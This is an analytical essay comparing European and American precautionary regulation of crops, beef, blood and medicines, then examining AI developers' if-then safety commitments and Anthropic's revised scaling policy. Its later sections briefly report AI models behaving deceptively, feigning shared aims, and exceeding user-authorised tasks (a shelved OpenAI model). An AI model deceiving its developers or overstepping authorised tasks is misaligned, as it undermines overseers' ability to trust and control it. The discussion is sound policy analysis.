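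A trade deal may matter more than the High Court judgment. Under the UK Government's *UK-EU SPS agreement*, Britain is due to align many food and farming rules with the EU's from 1 March 2028. British negotiators had wanted an exemption for gene editing, and *High Court ruling on gene editing puts SPS deal at risk* (Clarke, 2026) suggests that the ruling could weaken their position. *Has agri-food innovation taken a bullet?* (Morrison, 2026) reports that England's system will continue until 2028 but that its future after that is uncertain.

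The United States also tried to loosen its rule in 2020, when USDA exempted plants with certain simple changes that conventional breeding could have produced, and in many cases let developers decide for themselves whether their plants qualified. A federal court in California vacated the whole 2020 rule in December 2024, finding that the department had not adequately justified the exemptions. The older rules returned, so developers again ask USDA to exempt a plant from regulation. In August 2026 the department was seeking comments on such a petition for an early-blooming plum (Bergeson 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition to Deregulate Early Juvenile Blooming*). The same month it deregulated a chestnut tree with improved resistance to blight.

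| Rule | Trigger | Step | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Type of experiment | 4, with some 5 | In use, much looser than at first |
| USDA crop rule, 1987 | Engineering with plant-pest DNA | 5 | Back in use since a court vacated its 2020 replacement |
| EU directives, 1990 and 2001 | Genetic modification | 5 | In force, and still covers edited plants |
| England's Act, 2023 | Edits that breeding could have produced | 5 in form, but with a lighter burden | In use despite the High Court ruling |
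| EU regulation, 2026, category 1 | Size and number of edits | 5 in form, closer to 3 in substance | Applies from 17 July 2028 |

### Why the triggers were hard to change

NIH took two and a half years to revise its guidelines the first time and about three months each time after that. The EU's new regulation will apply ten years after the 2018 ruling. In 2008 and again in 2017, USDA proposed replacing its 1987 rule. It withdrew both proposals, then issued a new rule that lasted less than five years.

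Part of the difference is that NIH's rules were guidelines, while changing European law required agreement among the Commission, the Parliament and a majority of governments. By 2018, organic farmers and environmental groups had also come to rely on the old definition. Courts made change harder still. Courts in Europe, the United States and England recently ruled against lighter treatment of gene-edited plants, so a regulator has to justify relaxing a trigger as well as imposing one.

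The NIH experience supports putting the duty in law together with a procedure for revising the threshold, one that requires public notice, published reasons and committee members who don't do the research. It doesn't prove that legislators should keep triggers out of statutes, because if officials can change a threshold in three months, companies can lobby to have it removed just as quickly.

### Three explanations for the transatlantic split

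Distrust after the mad cow crisis explains the timing of the freeze well. In March 1996 the British government admitted that the cattle disease had probably spread to people, after years of official assurances that beef was safe. That autumn, large shipments of modified soya began arriving from the United States, and officials gave assurances that it was safe too. But the crisis cannot explain why Europe had already made genetic modification a trigger in 1990.

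Trade interests explain other parts of this history. American companies had developed many of the new crops and American farmers exported them, so the freeze cost Europe fairly little. American officials estimated that it cost their maize growers about $300 million a year. Europe kept importing modified soya, which it had approved in 1996 and which its livestock farmers needed for feed. Trade interests explain less well why Europe froze approvals when European companies such as Novartis and Zeneca had invested heavily in modified crops and wanted approvals to continue.

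The contrast between the American framework of 1986 and the European directives of 1990 is consistent with their different regulatory traditions. European officials could withhold permission on suspicion, while American agencies mostly worked under statutes written for familiar products. This gives some support to Jasanoff's claim that each country responds to biotechnology in keeping with its political culture. But ten years before the framework, the United States had led the world in restricting genetic research that had harmed no one. England stopped requiring precautionary licences for most gene-edited plants within six years of leaving the EU, although its courts and civil service had changed much less than its policy. It may return to EU rules because of a trade deal.

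Spain and France share EU law and a Continental legal tradition, but they treated the same modified crop differently. Both once grew an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998. France banned it in 2008, while Spain went on to grow nearly all of the EU's crop. Spanish farmers had a serious problem with the insect that the maize resists, and French politicians faced a strong movement against modified crops. These local interests and politics explain the difference better than the shared legal tradition does.

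Countries with different regulatory traditions have adopted much the same test for gene-edited plants. The American rule of 2020, the English Act of 2023 and the EU regulation of 2026 all regulate these plants more lightly if conventional breeding could have produced them. The most likely reasons are shared scientific advice and governments borrowing from one another. The EU and the United States still differ over crops with genes from unrelated species. The EU requires developers to prove each one safe, while American farmers plant such crops on tens of millions of hectares.

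## Counting precaution across many risks

Writers on transatlantic regulation often use the examples of chemicals and genetically modified crops, where Europe has a reputation for greater caution. Someone who picked leaded petrol and medicines instead would reach the opposite conclusion, so selected examples can mislead even when each one is accurate. To avoid this problem, several scholars since the early 2000s have compared many risks at once, but they still disagree about whether Europe has overtaken the United States in precaution.

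### Strict on one kind of beef, relaxed about another

In 1999 Pascal Lamy, then the EU's trade commissioner, said that Americans allow a product if nobody has proved a risk, while Europeans withhold authorisation if there is a chance of one. *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe* (Wiener and Rogers, 2002) checked this contrast against a longer list of risks. It found Europe stricter on climate change, guns and hormones in beef, among other risks, but the United States stricter on nuclear energy, fine-particle air pollution, smoking and teenage drinking.

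Beef was their most detailed case. Europe banned growth hormones in cattle, although the available science did not show that the meat harmed people. The United States was more cautious about mad cow disease. It banned cattle and certain cattle products from Britain in 1989, before it had found a case at home, while the EU did not ban British beef until 1996.

American regulators went further with blood. In August 1999 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told blood banks to reject donors who had spent more than six months in Britain between 1980 and 1996. Nobody had documented a case of the human disease spreading through blood, and the Red Cross expected to lose about 2% of its donors. A stricter proposal in 2001 threatened to cut the national blood supply by 5% to 8%. France considered a similar ban but rejected it, citing blood shortages. Both choices were defensible because a blood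 shortage can also kill patients.

Wiener and Rogers then tested five sets of explanations for this mixed pattern.

| Explanation | Evidence that fits | Evidence that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Each side weighed the merits | Banning British beef cost Americans little | Neither side published an analysis that would justify its choices |
| Political systems | Proportional representation gives Green parties seats in Europe | Europe was strict on hormones and lax on blood in the same years |
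| Risk perceptions | Europeans may see hormones and modified food as unnatural | France had a notorious scandal over HIV in blood, yet did not turn away donors who had visited Britain |
| Protecting domestic producers | Some EU officials said the hormone bans were meant to shield small farms | Rules on blood, speed limits and youth violence have little to do with trade |
| Legal systems | Americans can sue more easily after harm, so they may need fewer rules in advance | A general difference in law cannot explain opposite choices on similar risks |

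The legal explanation fits the blood case better than the table suggests. Almost every American state shields blood banks from liability, so patients there depended more on advance regulation. But Wiener and Rogers found that none of the five explanations accounted for the whole pattern, and concluded that the particular risk mattered more than the national system. That is a reasonable reading of their cases, but it explains little until someone specifies which features of a risk matter. They had also chosen their examples by hand, like the scholars they criticised.

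### A hundred risks drawn at random

In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005), Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues wanted a sample of risks that nobody had hand-picked. They spent about a year gathering published lists of risks, mostly from academic research on what people fear. The 403 lists contained 11,992 entries. The researchers removed entries about other regions and ones they could not study (such as a friend not appreciating a gift), then merged duplicates. They drew 100 risks at random from the 2,878 that remained.

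Two researchers independently judged whether Europe or the United States had stricter rules on each risk in every year from 1970 to 2004. They scored a year +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if the two were equal or they could not tell. A side that acted first counted as stricter until the other caught up, so acting early automatically moved the score toward that side. The researchers also weighted each score by their confidence in it, from 0 to 3, and rescaled the result to run from −1 to +1.

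Suppose Europe restricted a solvent in 1980 and the United States adopted an equally strict rule in 1990. The solvent would score +1 in ten of the 35 years and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.29. If the researchers rated their confidence at 2 out of 3 for those ten years, the weighted average would be 0.19.

Across all the risks and years, the average was 0.04 with the confidence weights and −0.02 without them. Neither differs significantly from zero. Between the first five years and the last five, the average moved towards Europe by 0.06 with the weights and 0.12 without them. A change of 0.06 would result if three risks in a hundred switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones and nothing else changed. The steady movement towards Europe began around 1990. The shift was largest for risks to the natural environment, at 0.19.

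| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equal throughout | 33, including 12 with no information |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards Europe | 21 |
| Shift towards the United States | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another pattern | 12 |

Scoring required a lot of judgment. One researcher's weighted scores were on average 0.10 higher than the other's, a larger gap than the shift they were trying to measure. When they suspected that a European rule existed but could not find it, one recorded a tie and the other recorded the United States as stricter. But both sets show the same slight rise after 1990, so the trend is more reliable than the level. Even the trend may partly reflect missing records, because the team, which was based in America, had more trouble finding European rules from the 1970s than recent ones.

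The entries also overlap. *The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso, 2014) summarises the 2011 book of the same name, edited by Wiener, Hammitt and others, which includes the count. The summary's list of the 100 risks has four entries on genetic engineering, all scoring 0.29. Highway safety and anti-ballistic missiles both score 0.67 towards Europe, although Wiener and Rogers had named highway safety as a field where Americans were stricter and had counted missile defence as an American precaution. The two studies probably differ on missiles because the later one treated them as the danger.

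The definition of "Europe" is a more serious problem for anyone interested in national culture. For each risk, Hammitt and colleagues tried to find the most precautionary European country, and used American state laws where those were earlier or stricter than federal ones. In the late 1970s, for example, Sweden and Norway joined the United States in banning aerosol sprays that contained ozone-destroying chemicals, while Britain, France and Italy did little. Sweden's ban would have made all of Europe look quick to act. A score that combines Swedish and Italian habits cannot describe either country's administrative culture.

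### Vogel's case for a reversal

Vogel (2012), in *The Politics of Precaution*, drew a bolder conclusion from detailed case studies. He found that American health, safety and environmental rules were generally stricter than Europe's from 1960 to 1990, and that Europe then took the lead. On food, the United States banned cancer-causing additives in 1958 and later restricted an artificial sweetener, several pesticides and a growth promoter for cattle. By the 1990s, Europe had stricter rules on hormones and genetically modified crops. On air pollution, the United States led on car exhaust and protecting the ozone layer, and Europe later led on climate change.

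Vogel did not mean that Europe and the United States had traded places on every risk. Neither had strict rules on climate change or genetically modified crops in the earlier period, and Europe later became the stricter of the two.

He attributes the change to public alarm, political leadership and standards of evidence. *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), his summary of the book in The Regulatory Review, describes how alarms about unacceptable risks became louder and more frequent in Europe after about 1990, while Americans grew more satisfied with existing rules. Both American parties had often supported strict regulation, and some of its largest expansions came under Republican presidents Richard Nixon and George H. W. Bush, but from the mid-1990s Republicans in Congress strongly opposed new environmental rules. European conservatives were more willing to support them, and EU leaders tied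 the growth of the single market to higher standards.

American and European officials also came to worry about different mistakes. American agencies faced growing demands for formal risk assessments, which help prevent needless restrictions on safe products. After several regulatory failures, Europeans used the precautionary principle to avoid leaving dangerous products on the market.

Vogel's account of party politics is persuasive about the United States but incomplete. LSE's *Book Review* (2012) notes that he does not explain why Republicans and Democrats diverged after earlier agreement, and that he gives too little weight to business lobbying. The timing of the change in evidence standards is also questionable. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) points out that presidents Carter and Reagan had already required agencies to analyse the costs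 and benefits of new rules, at least a decade before the supposed turning point. The EU began adopting similar analysis in 2001, when Vogel's theory implies it should have been moving away from it. Vogel could reply that courts and agencies took time to apply such requirements strictly, but that would make 1990 a less clear turning point.

### Should snowboarding count as much as smog?

Vogel and another critic, Adam Burgess, objected that the count gave every risk the same weight. Snowboarding, roller coasters and charcoal-broiled steak each count as much as smog, and the risk with the greatest US precaution relative to Europe is sake, the rice wine. If Europe became stricter on major risks while the United States became stricter on minor ones, an unweighted average would hide the difference. Hammitt and colleagues had acknowledged this limit.

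Wiener and colleagues replied that the United States has been stricter than Europe since 1990 on the most important risks, tobacco and fine-particle pollution, which kill more people than any other risk in either book. They added that the few risks on which Europe has become relatively stricter would have to be many times more important than all the others to support Vogel's conclusion.

Their point about tobacco and air pollution is strong, but the arithmetic supports them less than they suggest. Risks that did not change dilute the average shift but do not cancel it. In the table of patterns, 21 risks moved towards Europe and 14 towards the United States, producing a net shift of 0.11 towards Europe. If each of those 21 counted three times as much as any other risk, the shift would be 0.44, which is large on this scale. If the 14 counted triple instead, the average would move 0.15 towards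 the United States. The result therefore depends heavily on the weights, and neither side calculated any. Weights based on deaths would probably support Wiener, while weights based on political attention, which Vogel also accepts as a measure of importance, would probably support Vogel.

The two sides also disagreed about which risks to compare. Vogel limited his study to risks that businesses cause, which excluded terrorism and mad cow disease in donated blood. Wiener and colleagues answered that blood banks and hospitals are businesses too. They recounted their sample and found that businesses caused at least 80 of the 100 risks, directly or indirectly. Only five of those 80, or 6%, showed a full reversal from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. This recount is somewhat unfair to Vogel because it excludes risks where the two were equally strict before Europe became stricter,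 as happened with genetically modified crops. Their objection to his sampling is harder to answer, since he couldn't know whether his cases were typical even of business risks.

Morag-Levine also prefers Vogel's narrower set of risks, because her theory of legal tradition does not cover national defence.

### Medicines before sale

Drug approval shows that Americans do not always wait for proof of harm before regulating. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in the United States. A law passed the next year required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The drug could then go on sale unless the FDA objected in time.

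The difference from Europe became obvious with thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and in Britain the next year. When a company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better safety data. She did not know that the drug caused severe birth defects, and nobody had yet proved it. By the time the German manufacturer withdrew the drug in late 1961, it had harmed thousands of children, most of them outside the United States.

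In 1962 Congress tightened the law to require companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to get FDA approval before selling it. Britain had no compulsory licensing until 1971, when a 1968 law came into force, and West Germany passed its modern approval law only in 1976.

The American rule belongs at step 5 of the five-step scale. Kelsey withheld permission on suspicion, which theories of legal tradition associate with Continental officials. Alarm explains the 1938 law well but cannot fully explain the later gap, since West Germany suffered far more from thalidomide and took much longer to pass a comparable law. It was easier for the United States to respond quickly because it already had an agency with the power to review drugs and a reform bill before Congress.

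The Regulatory Review piece lists drug approval among the fields where American rules were stricter than European ones before 1990. Both Vogel's book and *The Reality of Precaution* find that the United States and Europe later converged, although neither had replaced its legal tradition. The eight medical risks in the random sample had an average weighted score of −0.01, almost exactly even, so drug approval does not show that Americans are cautious about medicine in general.

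### How dangerous people think a risk is

*Risk Perceptions and Risk Attitudes in the United States and Europe* (Weber and Ancker, 2010) reviews research that distinguishes how dangerous a choice seems to someone from how much danger that person will accept for a given reward. The common stereotype of Americans as risk-takers and Europeans as worriers combines the two.

In one study, people in China, the United States, Germany and Poland rated how risky various investments were and said how much they would pay for them. Americans saw the most risk and offered the least money, while the Chinese saw the least risk and offered the most. The Germans were closer to the Chinese than to the Americans. Once the researchers accounted for perceived risk, the national differences in price disappeared. The four groups were about equally willing to accept a given level of perceived risk.

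The researchers suspected that people see less risk in losing money when family or the state will help cover the loss. If so, the difference between Chinese and American participants should disappear for losses that nobody else can cover. In another experiment, Chinese participants took more risk than Americans with money, but not in choosing a painkiller or an essay topic.

These studies concern private choices, often about money, and their findings may not apply to officials who regulate technology. Weber and Ancker leave open how far the findings explain transatlantic differences in regulation. But if they apply to officials, two governments willing to accept the same amount of danger could still adopt different AI rules because they disagree about how dangerous the models are. Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance score would not measure that disagreement.

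Public fear does not reliably predict regulation. Surveys found Europeans and Americans similarly afraid of nuclear power, yet European countries kept building reactors while American utilities ordered no new ones for decades after 1980.

### What a lasting trait could explain

In the random sample, the United States is more precautionary on 36 risks and Europe on 31, roughly the split expected by chance. If a generally more precautionary culture affected all of Europe's rules, Europe should be more precautionary on most risks. The weighted average is 0.04, with a statistical uncertainty range of about −0.03 to 0.11. A large general difference is therefore unlikely, but ties recorded for lack of information would pull the average towards zero and could hide a moderate difference.

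The reversal that Vogel describes would also count against fixed national culture as an explanation, since a trait that stays the same cannot by itself explain a change. Vogel and Wiener disagree about whether the reversal happened, but both reject that explanation.

A lasting trait such as legal tradition could still matter in combination with something that changed. Until the late 1980s, most European environmental laws needed the agreement of every member government. The Single European Act of 1986 let a large majority decide, and between 1989 and 1991 the EU passed more environmental laws than in the previous twenty years. Morag-Levine suggests that the new voting rule gave Europe the capacity to regulate and that Europe's legal traditions shaped how it used that capacity. This is plausible, but in her account the voting rule explains when regulation increased, and tradition explains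 only the direction it took. To test the role of tradition, researchers would need to compare governments with different traditions that gained similar powers at about the same time.

Neither research design distinguishes between kinds of rule. If the other side has no rule, a disclosure duty scores the same +1 as a ban. The count therefore cannot show whether Americans and Europeans prefer rules based on triggers, licences or proof of harm.

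Variation within each country may predict AI rules better than any national average. In the 1970s, American law put new medicines at step 5 and industrial chemicals already on sale at step 2. Lawmakers would have had a domestic precedent for requiring approval if they thought of a frontier model as a new drug, and for waiting if they thought of it as an industrial chemical.

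## If-then commitments: the case for them and what happened when triggers were reached

AI companies wrote the first trigger-based rules for frontier models before legislatures had decided whether to treat such models more like new drugs or industrial chemicals. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. The policy set out levels of safeguards based loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months.

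Holden Karnofsky had worked on the idea that year with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In 2024 he set out the general case for if-then commitments in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

### Karnofsky's weapons example

An if-then commitment needs a capability, safeguards, a promise to wait, and a test that shows whether a model has the capability. Karnofsky's main example is a model that can coach an attacker through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model reaches the threshold if its advice gives such a person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of succeeding with a weapon that does catastrophic damage. He doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

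A developer whose model reaches the threshold may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so well that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. This is necessary because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that can't meet both conditions must not release the model or even store it, which in practice means pausing development when tests show that the threshold is near.

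Testing is the hardest part. The ideal experiment would tell novices to build and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, and nobody can run that. Researchers can instead have novices practise the hardest laboratory steps on a harmless microbe. They can also have a human expert answer novices' questions by chat, as a future model might, to learn where advice makes the most difference. Both methods take a lot of time and money, so most tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as quizzes on biology and chemistry.

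A quiz is far easier than coaching someone through building a weapon, so a model that fails it is probably well short of the threshold. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose 5% of new models have the dangerous capability, and all of those pass the quiz, along with 10% of the rest. Then any model that fails is safe, and one that passes has about a 34% chance of being dangerous. If general knowledge improves until 90% of the harmless models pass the same quiz, a pass raises the chance only from 5% to 5.5%, which makes the quiz nearly useless.

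Poor testing technique can also make a model look weaker than it is. After its policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reported in its public change log that some of its tests had left out basic methods for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. It also reported that it had promised tests with a safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale, but couldn't confidently predict that far ahead.

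Karnofsky saw the framework as a compromise between people who expect dangerous models soon and people who think they are decades away. The first group would get safeguards soon if it was right, while the second would expect to pay for little more than testing. A company could also plan ahead, hiring security staff before it needed them.

He acknowledged that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he thought early policies might need an escape clause in case a less careful rival was about to pull ahead. He hoped for a year or two of experiments by companies, then formal standards and outside audits, and finally regulation based on what had worked.

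### Sixteen signatures and twelve policies

Governments promoted the idea in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and to explain how it would keep the risks below them. If it could not, it would not develop or release the model. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) examines two other promises in the text, to assess risks "before and during training" where appropriate and to be transparent with the public. The second has an exception for disclosures that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information.

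Four more companies joined later. The signatories were supposed to publish their policies by a summit in France in February 2025, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted only twelve published policies that December. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, gave the same number in March 2026. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks.

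The twelve policies differ a good deal. METR's tables allow a rough check of how many contain the main parts of Karnofsky's proposal.

| Part of the proposal | Policies that have it |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 |
| Serious effort to draw out a model's full ability in tests | 7 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on use | 12 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
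| All of the above | 6 |

The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company. Every policy included safeguards, but half lacked either a condition requiring them at a definite point or a promise to stop without them. METR recorded only whether a policy covered a subject, so having every part does not guarantee quality.

Nine of the twelve companies are American, counting London-based Google DeepMind with its parent company. The other three are Korean, Canadian and Emirati, and none of the twelve is based in the European Union. This pattern is weak evidence about administrative culture because most frontier developers are American, and no agency or court had to accept the evidence behind these policies.

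### How much proof to ask for

If-then commitments soon became part of a dispute about evidence. Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Dawn Song and other prominent computer scientists argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that rules should rest on a scientific understanding of AI's risks. They wanted policymakers to ask how much danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with a search engine or a textbook. Otherwise, a government may impose costly rules to prevent an imaginary harm and neglect real ones.

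Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They cited the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s, which both called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. In their view, the first aim of AI policy should be to produce the missing evidence.

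Their concern applies more strongly to AI because developers control most of the evidence. Suppose a thorough test costs a developer 1 unit and has a 20% chance of revealing a dangerous capability, which would oblige the developer to spend 50 units on safeguards. Testing has an expected cost of 11 units, while not testing costs nothing. The American chemicals law of 1976 created much the same incentive because it required companies to hand over existing safety data but not to produce new data. The incentive reverses if the law requires safeguards for every model that a developer hasn't shown to be below the threshold, because skipping the test would then cost 50 units.

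Li and her colleagues also called for a "blueprint" that would match possible conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. The proposal closely resembles if-then commitments, a similarity noted in the newsletter Transformer. It narrows the disagreement because people can agree on what should happen if a model can coach a bioterrorist, even if they disagree about whether one will soon be able to.

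The agreement is real but incomplete. A blueprint whose conditions are demonstrated harms belongs at step 2 of the five-step scale, while one whose conditions are capabilities can reach step 4, so the old argument resumes as soon as someone drafts the conditions. A blueprint by itself also does not determine what happens when a test is inconclusive. If an inconclusive result creates no duty, the developer still has a reason not to test thoroughly.

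People may also stop believing that a trigger warrants action once it is reached. *Retroactive if-then commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes commitments a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI models showed deceptive behaviour or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and development has continued. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody had agreed to those triggers, and a model that deceives researchers in a contrived experiment is less alarming than "deceptive behaviour" would have sounded in 2020. But a company that wants to continue development can find a similar reason to discount almost any warning sign.

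### Safeguards without a clear result

In 2024 Karnofsky thought that even the best models were not close to his weapons threshold. By May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached a similar one. The company applied the stricter safeguards even though it hadn't shown that the model was dangerous. These included tighter security and programs called classifiers, which screen users' questions and the model's answers for weapons content. OpenAI did much the same in July with ChatGPT agent, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

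The commitments worked well here. Both companies treated doubt as a reason to act, even though no law required them to. Trigger-based rules need this high tolerance for uncertainty. When revising its policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had been able to introduce the safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs".

The doubt remained, however. According to Anthropic, its models eventually passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But as the quiz example shows, passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

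The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act too. A company that only suspects its model is dangerous can still adopt safeguards itself, but it has trouble convincing anyone else of the danger or making the case for binding its rivals.

### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language.

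| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied promise to pause if safeguards were not ready | No such promise |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Required whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by governments | Promised for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for automated AI research | Model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher | AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace |
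| Public reporting | Mostly about individual models | Overall risk report every three to six months, plus a roadmap of safety goals |

Anthropic's stated reasons were that thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, that the American political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. A RAND study of security for model weights had found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

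The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund report the company's argument that doing so could have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause. This resembles the incentive not to test, except that the developer has the test results and interprets them in its own favor. Weakening the required response removes the incentive, but also much of the threshold's purpose. Having an outside body decide when a model has crossed a threshold would address the problem while keeping the safeguards.

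Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his personal account of the change, he expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if competitors did not make similar promises. He was right, but he was also admitting that the earlier promise was weaker than it sounded. The first version of the escape clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second was much broader and could apply if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

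Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They think an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep, and they value the risk reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reporting. They also observe that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Their argument for honesty is sound, although it treats the drawbacks of a pause as fixed. The old promise was valuable partly because breaking it would embarrass the company, which made a pause somewhat more likely.

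On the five-step scale, Anthropic kept its current safeguards at step 4 and moved many of its future ones to step 3, where it discloses a risk but need not fix it first. All of this is still voluntary. In a later revision, version 3.1, Anthropic said explicitly that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate, but the revision does not require it to do so.

Within nine months, the same American company acted on an uncertain threshold and then withdrew its promise to stop at later ones, so national culture doesn't explain the change. The company's tolerance for uncertainty had not obviously fallen, but the expected disadvantage of acting alone had grown. This is closer to the industry explanation, in which a developer accepts precautions that its competitors have matched or that it can easily take.

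### A threshold that may already have been crossed

Anthropic raised its threshold for automated AI research as its models approached it. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this ability was becoming harder to rule out confidently and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would like. If the model had reached the threshold, Anthropic would have had to publish an argument that it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, and two weeks later version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one.

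The new wording also caused trouble, because doubling the pace of AI progress could mean either that models' overall abilities improve twice as fast or that each researcher gets twice as much done. Version 3.1 specified the first. A calculation by Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* shows that the difference is large. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must become four to nine times as productive. The threshold would therefore have applied much earlier under the reading that Anthropic rejected.

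In early November, Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. She relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her reading is plausible but hard to check. The policy compares today's pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, which may not be the pace of the previous year. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

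Crossing the threshold has modest consequences in any case. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to pursue the relevant goals on its roadmap and recommended that all developers make a strong argument for safety at that point. The version that took effect in July kept separate sections for the company's recommendations to the industry and its own risk reports. By late 2026, a dispute about whether Anthropic had reached its threshold was therefore mostly about disclosure.

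### A release that OpenAI called off

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

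This is the clearest case of a company giving up a planned release because of a safety test. It does not quite fit Karnofsky's approach, because the tests examined what the model tended to do, whereas his triggers concern what a model can do. In 2025, METR listed the three categories of danger in OpenAI's published framework as biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A policy that covered only those capabilities could have allowed the model's release.

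Commercial motives may have helped, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. The interruption was also short, ending when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A model that could help build weapons but otherwise behaved perfectly would be a harder test of the company's restraint, because customers would have no complaints.

### Tests that models outgrow

Tests of general ability have the same problem as biology tests. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded METR's set of tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The expanded set still had few tasks that the newest models could not do.

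Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon was 320 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 170 to 729. If a law had required safeguards at eight hours (480 minutes), the best estimate would have put the model below the threshold, but the range would have extended well above it. The developer and the regulator could have cited the same test to support opposite conclusions. Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' results by up to 20%.

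Early in 2026, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee doubted that colleagues could create software tasks hard enough to last the year, but they did produce harder ones. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were still growing fast but getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot had shown time horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, the time horizon would roughly triple during a six-month laboratory trial. Software skill differs from skill in biology, but this pace shows why a slow, careful test may describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

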